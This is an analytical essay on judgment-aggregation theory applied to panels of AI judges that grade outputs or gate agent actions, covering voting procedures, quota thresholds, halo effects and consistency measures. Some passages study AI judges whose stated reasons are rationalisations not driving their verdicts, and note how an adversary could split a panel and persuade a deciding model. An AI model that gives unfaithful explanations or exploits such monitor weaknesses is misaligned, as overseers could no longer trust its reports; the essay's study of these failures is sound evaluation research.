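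A simple model shows the effect of shared mistakes. Suppose three judges all give the same row 70% of the time, and otherwise each picks one of the four consistent rows at random. Two judges then disagree on a criterion 15% of the time, which is within the benchmark's range. Issue-by-issue majority contradicts itself in 2.8% of cases, compared with 9.4% if the judges always answered independently. A developer might well accept 2.8%, but the rate is low largely because the panel behaves almost like a single judge. The majority differs from Judge 1's answer on a given criterion only 7.5% of the time. All the contradictions fall in the 30% of cases where the judges answer separately, which are the cases the developer wanted a panel for, and the rate there is still 9.4%.

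Contradictions also disappear if each judge marks both criteria to match one overall impression, though the rubric then effectively has only one criterion. The theorems require every consistent row to have some chance of occurring, so they don't apply to such judges, and the majority can be consistent without resembling a veto group.

A developer who counts the contradictions on real cases and finds few can reasonably tolerate them. But a cleverer issue-by-issue rule is unlikely to make contradictions rare when the judges really disagree.

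### Which condition to give up

Giving up universal domain means assuming that some profiles never occur. One realistic pattern would be enough, in which judges differ only in strictness, so that every criterion a strict judge marks as met is also marked as met by the more lenient ones. List and Pettit call such a profile unidimensionally aligned, and on an odd panel the majority then gives exactly the middle judge's answers. Differences in strictness explained much of the disagreement in the Office benchmark, so many real profiles may come close. The folder profile doesn't fit, because Judge 2 is stricter about reversibility and Judge 3 about authorisation. A developer can't prevent such profiles. Letting the models discuss a case before voting might make them less common, but it could also spread one model's mistake to the others.

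Giving up only anonymity gains very little. Pauly and van Hees proved in 2006, as List reports, that the only rules left for "all criteria met" copy a single judge, so the developer would pay for several models and use one. List and Pettit suggest a milder arrangement that also relaxes systematicity: one member decides, but only when the group's answers clash. An AI panel could give this role to its strongest model, but the hardest cases would then depend on that model alone. Anyone trying to get a bad output approved would only have to split the panel and convince that model.

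A developer can relax systematicity in two ways. The first is to let the formula vary between propositions but keep the issue-by-issue condition, which results in a veto group for "all criteria met" and a dictator for "at least two of three". The second is to drop the issue-by-issue condition, which allows many more rules, such as calculating the verdict from the panel's findings on the criteria. The panel will then sometimes overrule a majority on some question. Dietrich and List also note that the issue-by-issue condition is needed to prevent manipulation, whether by judges who misreport or by whoever chooses the questions.

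A panel that gives up completeness can leave questions open and pass them to a person. List and Pettit report that requiring more than (k − 1)/k of the votes guarantees consistency, where k is the number of propositions, counting a proposition and its negation as one. The folder example has three propositions, so five judges would need four votes to settle anything. With six criteria and an overall verdict, k is 7, and five judges would have to be unanimous. List and Pettit warn that most groups with such rules would get little done. AI judges agree more often than the uniform model assumes, so there might be few enough open cases to manage, but they would include most of the difficult ones.

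The last option is to accept inconsistent results. List and Pettit dismiss this for groups that have to act on their judgments. An agent is in the same position when it is told that an action is authorised, reversible and yet blocked. Inconsistency matters much less for a benchmark that publishes only average pass rates, for each criterion and overall, because nobody uses its verdicts on a single output to decide what to do.

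## Whether each AI judge agrees with itself

The impossibility theorems assume that every judge is consistent, so any contradiction must come from combining the answers. But a real AI judge can also break the decision rule within its own answers. In this table, Judge 1 finds that an action meets both criteria and still blocks it.

| | Authorised? (p) | Can be undone? (q) | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
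| Judge 1 | yes | yes | block |
| Judge 2 | yes | yes | allow |
| Judge 3 | yes | no | block |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **block** |

The bottom row is the same as in the folder example, but here Judge 1 broke the rule. If it had followed the rule, two of the three judges would have allowed the action and the majority would have been consistent.

If the rubric has a written decision rule, a developer can find inconsistent rows by applying the rule to each judge's criterion answers and comparing the result with that judge's verdict. If each judge independently breaks the rule in 5% of cases, a panel of three has at least one inconsistent row in 14% of cases. These rows can cause contradictions even in a rubric with no minimally inconsistent set of three or more, because the absence of such sets rules out contradictions only when every judge is consistent.

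### Schematic adherence

Many rubrics have no written rule for weighing the criteria and leave that to the judge. For these rubrics, *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure called schematic adherence. It is the share of the variation in a judge's overall verdicts that can be explained by a regression on the judge's own criterion scores.

For judgment i, let fᵢ₁, …, fᵢₖ be the criterion scores and oᵢ the overall verdict. The simpler of two models gives each criterion a fixed weight:

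oᵢ = β₀ + β₁fᵢ₁ + … + βₖfᵢₖ + εᵢ

The second model adds the square of each score and the product of each pair of scores, so that the effect of one criterion can depend on another. If ôᵢ is the predicted verdict and ō the average verdict, the share of variance explained is:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ(oᵢ − ôᵢ)² / Σᵢ(oᵢ − ō)²

Schematic adherence is the higher of the two models' R² values. It equals 1 if the criterion scores account for all the variation in the verdicts and 0 if they account for none.

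Feuer and colleagues tested four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Each judge compared a model's answer with a baseline model's answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict, all in a single reply. It used a five-step scale for each of these six judgments.

| Judge | Schematic adherence |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 |
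| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.10–0.13 |

All four models are now old, so a developer would need to repeat the measurement on current judges.

A low value means that no single weighting of the criterion scores comes close to reproducing the verdicts, so a reader can't tell from the scores why the judge preferred one answer. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) quotes the range of 0.10 to 0.74 from the earlier paper and treats the unexplained part as bias from outside the rubric. That goes too far, because a judge can get a low score for reasons other than bias.

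The judges were told to consider how to weight the criteria for each task. A judge that puts correctness first for a maths question and style first for a poem is following its instructions, but a regression that uses the same weights for every question will leave much of this variation unexplained. Unreadable replies can also distort the score, because the program recorded a tie whenever it could not find a label. The failure rate was 0.06% for GPT-4o-mini, but ranged from 8% to 40% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, depending on the setup. If the program finds the verdict but misses the criterion labels, it pairs a real verdict with false ties.

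The regression may also have the wrong form for the decision rule. Suppose a judge always follows the rule "pass only if the output meets all five criteria", and outputs meet each criterion half the time, independently. The second model has terms for single criteria and pairs but none for all five together, so it can explain only 15/31 of the variance in the judge's verdicts, and the judge scores 0.48 despite never breaking the rule. With only two criteria, the product term reproduces the rule exactly and the judge scores 1. For a rubric with a written rule, counting how often the judge breaks it is a better test.

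Task-specific weighting alone probably doesn't explain DeepSeek's 0.10, since GPT-4o-mini reached 0.74 with the same prompt. A developer wouldn't notice the problem from the benchmark's final rankings, because the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance once Feuer and colleagues had converted the judgments into a ranking of models.

A high value can also mislead. A judge whose verdict always copies its style score gets a perfect 1, even if the developer cares mostly about correctness. So does a judge that picks its verdict first and then scores every criterion to match.

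### Halo effects

Psychologists call this last pattern a halo effect, in which one general impression influences the scores on separate criteria. Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of their five criteria. Some of that correlation may be genuine, since good answers are often both correct and complete, but it is hard to see why conciseness and safety should correlate so closely.

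Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used a method that better separates the two explanations. Twelve AI judges scored 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English, and the Portuguese essays received a separate score for each of five competencies. A statistical model estimated how good each essay was, how strict each judge was and how hard each competency was. Sunkavalli then checked whether the differences between the actual and predicted scores were correlated across competencies. If a judge scores an essay higher than the model predicts on both grammar and argument, that suggests a halo.

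The scores that a judge gave in a single call showed a halo effect, meaning that a common impression influenced them all. Scoring each competency in a separate call halved the effect, although Sunkavalli added that test after registering the study plan and calls it exploratory. Trained human raters show halos too. The planned comparison, which used different essays and scales for people and models, suggested that the AI judges' halos were as large as the humans' or larger. When Sunkavalli compared them on the same scales, there was no credible evidence that the AI judges had larger halos.

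Some of the overlap between criteria may come from how judges read them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that models often apply their own understanding of a criterion and confuse, for example, fluency with relevance. Developers contribute to this confusion. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three papers that asked models to rate fluency on the same summarisation benchmark, and only one used the definition given to the benchmark's human raters.

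When a judge's overall impression of an answer influences its score on every criterion (a halo effect), contradictions become rarer, but only because the rubric then has little more than one real criterion. The obvious remedy is to judge each criterion in a separate call, provided the resulting verdicts are at least as accurate.

### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once

In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch ran the same three judges in two ways for *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. In the first run, each judge saw one criterion per request. Eight days later, it read the whole rubric at once and answered every criterion again. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all fast, cheaper models. The test had 5,003 pairs of an output and a criterion, in nine datasets from seven public benchmarks with human judgments.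 Two datasets used yes-or-no criteria, and the other seven mostly used graded levels.

Any comparison of this kind needs a baseline, because a judge can give different answers to the same request. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that repeating a judgment at temperature 1.0, a setting that makes a model's replies more random, changed the outcome 13.6% of the time on average. To get this baseline, Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the whole-rubric requests for a tenth of the outputs.

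| Judge | Accuracy, whole rubric minus one at a time | Answers that differed between the two modes | Answers that differed on a plain rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 points | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 points | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 points | 22.6% | 12.1% |

Luna and Gemini were slightly more accurate when they read the whole rubric, but the advantage came from a single dataset of essays by English learners, where both gained about six points. Without that dataset, none of the three judges was reliably more accurate with either the whole rubric or separate calls. Accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer separate calls, which cost nearly twice as much for Luna and Gemini.

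The answers changed far more than the accuracy did. On the outputs that the judges graded three times, switching modes changed more answers than rerunning did, by 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek. None of these gaps is likely to be due to chance. Model updates during the eight days could explain part of the difference, since the requests didn't specify a fixed version. Sunkavalli found that moving to the next model version could shift essay scores by as much as 133 points out of 1,000. More than half of the changes seen after switching modes would probably have happened on a plain rerun too. Luna had to run at temperature 1.0. The other two ran at 0, which is supposed to minimise randomness, but they still changed 7% and 12% of their answers on a plain rerun.

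Changes between modes were less common for yes-or-no criteria, ranging from 3.4% to 13.7% depending on the judge and dataset. These rates are still high for a rubric with several criteria, because under "all criteria met" a single changed answer can reverse the overall verdict. If each answer has an 11.8% chance of changing, which was Luna's rate on both yes-or-no datasets, and the changes are independent, at least one of six answers will change 53% of the time.

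Neither run asked for an overall verdict, so the study doesn't show how often a judge breaks a decision rule. But it suggests that violations can arise when developers ask for the criteria in one request and the verdict in another, because the verdict may then reflect criterion answers that differ from the recorded ones. Different wording in the two requests adds to the risk. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten models on 600 question-answer pairs and found that detailed prompts lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, with little effect on accuracy. A judge could therefore contradict itself just because it marked the criteria under a detailed prompt and gave its verdict under a short one.

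Rao and Callison-Burch also combined the three judges, taking the median level for graded criteria and the majority for yes-or-no ones. They compared the result with the most accurate single judge on each dataset, chosen from the three language models and Jev, a cheaper classifier that returns only probabilities. When the judges assessed one criterion at a time, the combination was significantly worse than the best judge on three of the nine datasets, by up to 12.8 points, and level or slightly behind on the rest. When they assessed whole rubrics, it was worse on all nine, by up to 14.7 points.

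The largest gap was on the learners' essays, where Gemini matched the human raters' level about 30% of the time and the other two judges about 15%. All three marked the essays too low, Gemini the least, so the median mostly followed the two weaker judges. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the panel, because the researchers picked the best judge using the same data, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which judge was best. Still, on these datasets a developer with a few hundred human labels might do better to find the strongest judge than to add two more, especially since the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

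### Stated reasons that don't drive the verdict

A judge's criterion scores, verdict and explanation can all agree even though something else determined the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested for this by changing irrelevant labels while keeping the text the same. Judges compared two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by an older program that extracts sentences. The summaries had either no labels, correct source labels, swapped labels, or an impressive but meaningless badge in place of the labels.

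The labels shifted both the verdicts and the explanations. To isolate the effect on explanations, Tapwal and colleagues also measured how much a judge's reasons changed when its verdict stayed the same. If swapping the labels on the same texts doesn't change a judge's verdict but does change the qualities it cites in support, at least one of its explanations is a rationalisation. A check for violations of the decision rule wouldn't catch this, because the criterion scores can shift along with the verdict.

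In Tapwal and colleagues' remedy, the judge first writes a note on each criterion, citing passages from the source, and can't change these notes later. It then scores each criterion using only the notes, and a weighted sum of the scores decides which summary wins. Judges were much less sensitive to the labels with this method than when asked directly for a preference. The judge could still choose its passages selectively, but a reviewer can check the passages against the source.

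### Asking for the verdict or computing it

The last step of that method raises a choice for any panel between asking each judge for its overall verdict and computing the verdict from the judge's answers on each criterion. Computing it makes each judge consistent with itself, so any contradiction that remains comes from combining the judges.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applies this approach to matching patients with clinical trials. A language model translates the trial's requirements and the patient's record into formal conditions. It marks each condition as observed in the record, filled in by a stated policy, or unresolved. A logic solver then works out whether the patient is eligible and which conditions would have to change to reverse the decision.

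To test any system that explains its decisions, the paper also proposes changing the condition the system named as decisive and checking whether the decision flips. The solver always passes this test if the language model has translated the text correctly. On two sets of patient–trial pairs, this system was more accurate than the alternatives, including those that asked a language model for the decision. But the "correct" answers for the larger set came from a panel of five GPT-5 judges, and a clinician checked only a sample.

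Clinical trials suit this method because they list their requirements in advance. Most rubrics are less complete. Suppose the user authorised deleting a folder and a backup exists, but a judge notices that a running program is still writing to the folder. If the developer asks the judge for a verdict, it may answer "authorised; can be undone; block". This breaks the decision rule, but blocking is correct. If the developer instead computes the verdict from the judge's other answers, the agent deletes the folder and the log omits the judge's objection.

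Computed verdicts also depend on every criterion answer being right. Under the rule "all criteria met", one wrong answer is enough to fail a good output, so with a long rubric even a fairly accurate judge's computed verdict can fail most good outputs. The judge's own overall verdict might be more accurate, but the criterion answers would then no longer explain it.

Adding a final criterion, such as "there is no other serious reason to block this action", lets a judge account for unexpected problems while the verdict is still computed. But this criterion is vague, so a judge could use it to express a general impression or a reaction to an irrelevant label. Requiring the judge to name the reason and cite evidence for it would make such answers easier to check.

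For most panels, a sensible default is to act on the computed verdict, but also ask the judge for its own verdict after it has answered the criteria, and record every case where the two differ. Some differences will be noise, which the developer can estimate by repeating the request. People can then review a sample of the rest. If the reviewers usually agree with the judge's own verdict, the rubric probably lacks a criterion or has the wrong decision rule. If they usually agree with the computed verdict, the judge is bad at applying the rule, and the developer can safely ignore its overall verdicts. For actions that can't be undone, the agent could ask the user whenever the two verdicts differ, though this would interrupt the user more often.

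## Voting on the criteria or voting on the overall verdict

Once each judge's overall verdict follows from its own criterion answers, the developer still has to decide what the judges vote on. Under the premise-based procedure, they vote on the criteria:

1. Take a majority vote on each criterion.
2. Apply the decision rule to the results to get the panel's verdict.

Under the conclusion-based procedure, they vote on the overall verdict:

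1. Apply the decision rule to each judge's answers to get that judge's verdict.
2. Take a majority vote on those verdicts.

In the folder example, both criteria pass by two votes to one, so the premise-based procedure allows the deletion. The conclusion-based procedure blocks it because only Judge 1 would allow it. The two procedures always agree when there is only one judge, as Mongin (2018) points out.

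The conclusion-based procedure gives an overall verdict but no collective judgment on the criteria. In *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, Slavkovik (2016) accepts that this may be enough in law but calls it unacceptable for judgment problems in general. Endriss and colleagues leave the procedure out of their analysis for the same reason. The missing judgments matter less for a gate that only has to allow or block an action.

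The premise-based procedure answers every question, and its verdict always fits its findings on the criteria. Those findings can still contradict each other if the criteria are connected. Dietrich and Mongin (2010), in *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation*, give the condition that prevents this. The panel must have an odd number of judges, and no minimally inconsistent set made up only of criteria (one that becomes consistent if any member is removed) can have three or more members. The earlier rubric, which set a word limit and required quoting a long policy in full, does not meet this condition.

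### Which procedure is stricter

Suppose n judges apply the rule "allow only if every criterion is met" to k criteria. Let Sⱼ be the set of judges who accept criterion j, and A the set who would allow the action. A judge allows the action exactly when it accepts every criterion, so

A = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₖ.

If the conclusion-based procedure allows the action, A contains more than n/2 judges. Every Sⱼ contains A, so every criterion has more than n/2 supporters, and the premise-based procedure allows the action too. The converse is false, as the folder example shows. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) states this relation for a jury with two issues.

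Three consistent judges can assess two criteria in 64 ways. The premise-based procedure allows the action in 16 of them, and the conclusion-based procedure in 10. The six cases in which only the premise-based procedure allows the action are the contradictory tables counted earlier.

For a safety gate with this kind of rule, switching from the premise-based to the conclusion-based procedure can therefore only add blocks, provided every judge follows the rule. Whether the extra blocks are worthwhile depends on how many of them stop bad actions, which depends on the judges' accuracy. If a judge doesn't follow the rule, switching can remove a block. Suppose Judge 1 accepts both criteria, Judge 2 accepts only the first but allows the action anyway, and Judge 3 rejects both. Voting on the judges' stated verdicts allows the action, but voting on the criteria blocks it. Computing each judge's verdict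 from its answers on the criteria prevents this.

If meeting any one criterion is enough, the conclusion-based procedure becomes the more permissive one. Every judge who accepts a particular criterion would then allow the action, so a majority for that criterion means a majority for the action. In Kornhauser and Sager's criminal appeal, for example, each ground for reversal failed by two votes to one, but two of the three judges would have reversed the conviction.

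The conclusion-based procedure leans toward whichever verdict a single criterion can settle. If an output must meet every criterion, a judge will block it for one unmet criterion, so judges who object to different things can form a majority for blocking. If meeting any one criterion is enough, judges who find different grounds for allowing the output can likewise form a majority for allowing it. If an output must meet at least two of three criteria, neither procedure is always stricter. In the five-judge table from the Ostrogorski example, the output passes when judges vote on the criteria and fails when they vote on the verdict. Swapping "met" and "not met" throughout the table reverses both results.

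### When every judge would block

The hardest case for the premise-based procedure needs a third criterion, for example that the action affects only the user's current project.

| | Authorised? | Can be undone? | Within the project? | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | no | block |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | yes | block |
| Judge 3 | yes | no | yes | block |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | **block** |

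Each criterion passes by two votes to one, so the premise-based procedure allows an action that all three judges would block. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, describes the same pattern in a negligence claim, where the court must find a duty of care, a breach of it and resulting damage. "Paretian" refers to the Pareto principle, which says a group should choose an outcome that all its members prefer. Nehring considers this conflict more serious than the original dilemma. A group that cares about reasons can expect to overrule a majority sometimes, but overruling all its members is much harder to defend.

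With two criteria, a panel that votes on each criterion can't pass an output that every judge fails. Each of the n judges accepts the output on at most one criterion, so there are at most n acceptances, and two majorities need at least n + 1. With more criteria, such passes can become fairly common. Suppose an output meets every criterion, and three judges are each right about each criterion 90% of the time, with independent errors. Every judge fails the output while the panel passes it in 0.3% of cases with three criteria and 13% with ten. With ten criteria, the panel contradicts itself in 47% of cases, so these passes make up more than a quarter of its contradictions.

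A higher threshold can prevent the panel from finding every criterion met when no judge would allow the action. Suppose there are k criteria, and the panel needs more than 1 − 1/k of the votes to find each one met. If all k pass, fewer than 1/k of the judges reject any one criterion. Even if different judges reject each criterion, at least one judge accepts all k and would allow the action. With three criteria, the threshold is all three votes on a panel of three, or four votes on a panel of five. With six criteria, a panel of five has to be unanimous on each one, which is the whole-panel veto discussed earlier.

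For other decision rules, no threshold works. Suppose an output passes if it meets at least three of four criteria, and every judge rejects a fourth criterion added to the table above. Each judge finds two criteria met and fails the output, but a panel that votes on each criterion by majority finds three met and passes it. Requiring unanimity on each criterion fixes this case but creates the opposite conflict in another. If every judge accepts the fourth criterion and each rejects a different one of the other three, every judge would pass the output, but the panel finds only one criterion met and fails it. Nehring proved that for the rule "at least L of k", with k of four or more and L strictly between 1 and k, only a dictatorship avoids such conflicts if the panel decides each criterion separately. The same is true of any rule that depends on five or more criteria, if meeting more criteria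 never hurts and no single criterion is necessary or sufficient for a pass.

The main reply is that two judges outvoted each objection. If Judge 1 had raised all three objections and Judges 2 and 3 had raised none, every criterion would have the same two-to-one majority, and two judges would allow the action. The two cases differ only in who holds the objections. Nehring argues that this shouldn't matter when the evidence for each criterion is separate, because the judges' answers on the criteria then contain everything relevant to the verdict. The table also fits a good action better than a bad one, since the judges made three mistakes between them if the action meets all three criteria and at least four if it fails any.

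Nehring does not extend this reply to every group. Two people consider an investment that returns ten times its cost if two independent events both occur, and nothing otherwise. One gives the events probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives 10% and 90%. Each therefore puts the chance of success at 9%, below the 10% needed to break even. Averaging their estimates event by event gives 50% for each event and 25% for success, so the group would invest although neither member would. If the money is their own, Nehring thinks their shared refusal should normally stand. If they are trustees for a child, their estimates matter only as information for reaching a good decision, and their preferences over the outcome have no independent weight.

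AI judges are much closer to the trustees, since they have no personal stake in whether an agent deletes a folder. The premise-based verdict is therefore defensible even against a unanimous panel, at least when the developer has computed each judge's verdict from its criterion answers, because the computed verdicts add no information. If the judges gave their own verdicts, a unanimous "block" may mean that they all noticed a danger the rubric omits. Nehring also allows that when judges are not fully rational, a judge's pattern of answers on the other criteria may indicate how far to trust its answer on this one. For actions that can't be undone, it would be sensible for the agent to ask the user whenever every judge would block, whatever the majorities on the criteria.

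### Reasons the panel can state

The usual argument for the premise-based procedure is that a group should be able to give reasons for what it does. According to Nehring, Philip Pettit holds that deciding from shared reasons is part of what makes a group an agent in its own right, and writers on democracy have argued that such reasons make a decision more legitimate. Nehring replies that legitimacy matters when someone contests a decision. Stated reasons can justify siding with a minority against the majority, but using them to overrule everyone has little point.

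Stated reasons are more clearly useful for AI panels. A developer who reads "authorised; can be undone; allowed" can check each finding against the record and correct a particular judge or criterion if a finding is wrong. The conclusion-based procedure returns only "blocked". In the folder example, the two judges who block don't agree on why, since each rejects the other's only reason.

A log can still list each judge's objections, which is often enough for an agent to act on. If the agent gets explicit permission from the user and Judge 3 changes its answer, two judges will allow the deletion. In the three-criterion table, the agent would have to satisfy two of the three judges. But the listed objections aren't findings by the panel, since a majority rejected each one.

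The conclusion-based procedure can also give different verdicts on two actions that received the same number of votes on each criterion. Suppose that, for another action, Judges 1 and 2 accept both criteria and Judge 3 rejects both. Each criterion has two votes, as in the folder example, but this time two judges would allow the action. A developer who sees only the totals for each criterion could not predict which action the panel will block.

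Kornhauser and Sager, the lawyers who discovered the problem, admitted that they had "no clear understanding of how a court should proceed" (quoted in Grossi and Pigozzi, 2012). Dietrich and Mongin report that Kornhauser and Sager later proposed having the judges vote on which procedure to use. That suits a court better than an AI panel, because the panel's developer can choose a procedure in advance and apply it to every case. Judges who vote on the procedure case by case could also pick the one that gives the verdict they want. Mongin found in 2018 that legal scholars still had no clear-cut solution.

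### What counts as a criterion

Dietrich and Mongin asked whether a panel can combine the merits of both procedures. They kept two requirements from the premise-based approach: the issue-by-issue condition, applied only to the criteria, and acceptance of any criterion answer that all the judges give. From the conclusion-based approach they kept only the modest requirement that the panel adopt any verdict that all the judges reach. Three properties of the rubric decide whether this is possible. In each, a "criterion answer" means a criterion or its negation:

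- Some minimally inconsistent set contains at least three criterion answers.
- Some minimally inconsistent set becomes consistent if two of the criterion answers in it are negated.
- Chains of conditional entailment lead from every criterion answer to every other.

If a rubric has all three properties and the panel must give complete and consistent answers, one judge dictates the panel's answer on every criterion. If the criteria always determine the verdict, that judge dictates the verdict too. A panel that may leave questions open can have a veto group instead of a dictator.

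The connections can run through the verdict, so they arise even when the criteria are unrelated to each other. All four rubrics in this table have the second property.

| An output passes if it meets | Three criterion answers in one minimally inconsistent set? | Chains between all criterion answers? | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| both of two criteria | no | no | majority vote on each criterion |
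| at least two of three | no | yes | majority vote on each criterion |
| all of three | yes | no | more than two-thirds of the votes to find a criterion met |
| at least three of four | yes | yes | copying one judge |

A rubric can move down this table if the judges also vote on the decision rule. With two criteria and a fixed rule, the panel can't reach a verdict that every judge rejects. Suppose the judges also vote on whether the rule "allow if authorised and reversible" applies to this kind of action. Judge 1 accepts both criteria but thinks the rule doesn't apply, and so blocks. Judges 2 and 3 accept the rule but each reject a different criterion, as before. The rule and both criteria each get two votes, so the panel allows an action that every judge would block.

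The outcome also depends on which propositions the developer treats as criteria. Dietrich and Mongin consider a panel that votes on p, q and the verdict, then infers its position on the decision rule from the majority answers. In the folder example, the panel would conclude that the rule is false, although all three judges accept it. A developer who inferred a panel's decision rule from its majority answers could make the same mistake.

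The result of the premise-based procedure also depends on how finely the rubric divides the criteria. In the three-criterion table, suppose the developer merges "authorised" and "can be undone" into one criterion. Judge 1 accepts the merged criterion, but Judges 2 and 3 reject it, so the procedure now blocks the action, even though every judge's assessment of the original criteria is unchanged. Merging either of the other pairs has the same effect.

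Under the "every criterion" rule, the containment proof shows that splitting a criterion can only move the premise-based procedure towards allowing, and merging criteria can only move it towards blocking. Merging all of them into one gives the conclusion-based procedure. Good practice favours splitting, and the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* lists compound assertions among the faults that its rubric writers had to correct. Splitting makes each question easier to grade, but under this rule it also makes the panel more permissive, so the developer may need to raise the voting threshold to compensate.

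Some rubrics have more than two layers. For instance, facts about a file may determine whether an action is reversible, which then helps to determine the verdict. *Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others* (Dietrich, 2015) extends the premise-based procedure to any such order of priority. The panel's judgment on a proposition then depends only on the judges' answers to the propositions relevant to it. The developer still has to specify which propositions are relevant to which others.

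### One specialist for each criterion

A panel of specialists, with one judge for each criterion, uses the premise-based order without any voting. This avoids contradictions, but each judge decides its criterion alone. If the judges are right 90% of the time, 10% of the criterion answers are wrong, compared with 2.8% for a majority of three judges with independent errors. The specialists need only a third as many judgments as three judges voting on every criterion.

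A panel of specialists can also reach a verdict that its own members would have rejected. Suppose the developer assigns authorisation to Judge 2 from the folder example and reversibility to Judge 3. Judge 2 finds that the user authorised the deletion and Judge 3 finds that it can be undone, so the panel allows it. Both judges would have blocked the deletion if each had judged the whole case.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, show that the problem is general. Under plausible conditions, a group can't both give two or more members or subgroups the right to decide particular propositions and promise to accept whatever everyone accepts. The name comes from Amartya Sen's paradox about individual rights. Nehring found that a milder division of labour can cause the same problem. Suppose a panel decides each criterion by weighted majority and gives a coding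 model extra weight on reversibility only. If that extra weight changes which groups of judges can win the vote on reversibility, the panel will overrule a unanimous verdict for some combination of judgments.

This objection is weak when the judges are AI specialists. The conflict disappears if the specialists have no opinion on each other's criteria, or defer to each other. A judge that sees only its own criterion, as Anthropic's guide recommends, never forms an overall verdict that the panel could overrule. Even if it did, the developer chose specialists because each should judge its own criterion better than the others would, so its opinion on their criteria deserves little weight. A bigger worry is that no judge looks at the whole case, so a danger that no single criterion covers may go unnoticed.

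### Combining values and combining people

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) distinguish two tasks that developers often conflate. Value aggregation combines different considerations, such as privacy and historical importance, into an assessment of one option. Social aggregation combines the judgments or preferences of different people. In a table with a row for each judge and a column for each criterion, value aggregation combines the entries in a row, and social aggregation combines the entries in a column. The premise-based procedure starts with the columns, while the conclusion-based procedure starts with the rows.

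In Baum and Slavkovik's example, a moderation system must decide whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. Removing it protects the dignity of the child in the picture but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up has the opposite effects and also keeps a public-domain image available. That gives removal one favourable mark and leaving it up two. If an option needs two favourable marks, only leaving the post up is permissible. If any unfavourable mark rules an option out, neither is permissible. The marks are the same under both rules, so even agreeing on all of them wouldn't settle what to do.

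They conclude that social aggregation can't replace value aggregation and "merely relocates it", often out of sight. For example, when a panel votes only on overall verdicts and has no written decision rule, each judge weighs the criteria in its own way, and the vote hides the differences. The premise-based procedure forces the developer to write the rule down, which makes the value judgment visible but doesn't justify it.

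Baum and Slavkovik's account concerns human stakeholders, whereas a majority of language models doesn't represent anyone's values. Baum and Slavkovik also argue that some decisions belong to particular people. Whether the user authorised an action is probably one of these, so when the judges disagree about it, asking the user is better than counting votes.

### What rubric benchmarks do

The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* uses the premise-based order, with three judges voting on each assertion rather than on the answer as a whole. It then takes an average instead of applying a pass-or-fail rule, so a system's score is the share of all assertions that a majority of the judges passes. The order can still affect the score. If an answer has three assertions and each judge fails a different one, the answer gets 100%, although each judge alone would give it 67%. Averaging the judges' marks on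 each assertion, instead of voting, would give 67% in either order.

*LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests AI research agents on 203 tasks with 4,014 criteria. A single judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passes or fails each criterion, and a task's score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. With one judge, voting on the criteria and voting on the overall verdict give the same result. While choosing the judge, Wang and colleagues tried a majority vote over three runs of the same model on each criterion. Agreement with human labels rose only from 84.25% to 84.33%, which is unsurprising because the model gave the same answer in all three runs 98.8% of the time.

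No published experiment appears to have compared voting on criteria with voting on overall verdicts using the same panel of AI judges. The closest work measures how far judges share mistakes. Kohli found that established methods of combining votes could not make up for the accuracy a panel loses when its judges share mistakes.

If the log contains every judge's answer to every criterion, a developer can compute both verdicts with a short program, without calling the models again. People then need to label only the cases where the verdicts differ, because the other cases can't favour either procedure. Under the "every criterion" rule, the premise-based procedure allows all of these cases and the conclusion-based procedure blocks them, so the premise-based procedure is right more often if people would allow more than half of them. If the verdicts differ in 2.8% of cases, as in the earlier model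 of three judges with shared mistakes, people would need to label about 280 of 10,000 logged cases.

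## Other ways to guarantee a consistent result

The premise-based procedure avoids contradictions by voting only on the criteria and computing the verdict from the results. A developer can also let the panel vote on both the criteria and the overall verdict, and change the rule for counting the votes.

### Acceptance thresholds

A quota rule gives each proposition its own threshold, and the panel accepts a proposition if at least that many judges do. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, worked out which thresholds exclude a contradiction. Let n be the number of judges and mₓ the number of votes needed to accept proposition x. The rule is always consistent if and only if every minimally inconsistent set Z satisfies

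Σ mₓ > n(|Z| − 1),

where the sum runs over the propositions in Z and |Z| is their number.

Counting rejections shows why this condition is enough. If the panel accepts x, at most n − mₓ judges reject it. If the panel accepted everything in Z, there would be at most n|Z| − Σ mₓ rejections across Z, which the condition makes fewer than n. At least one judge would then have rejected nothing in Z and would be inconsistent.

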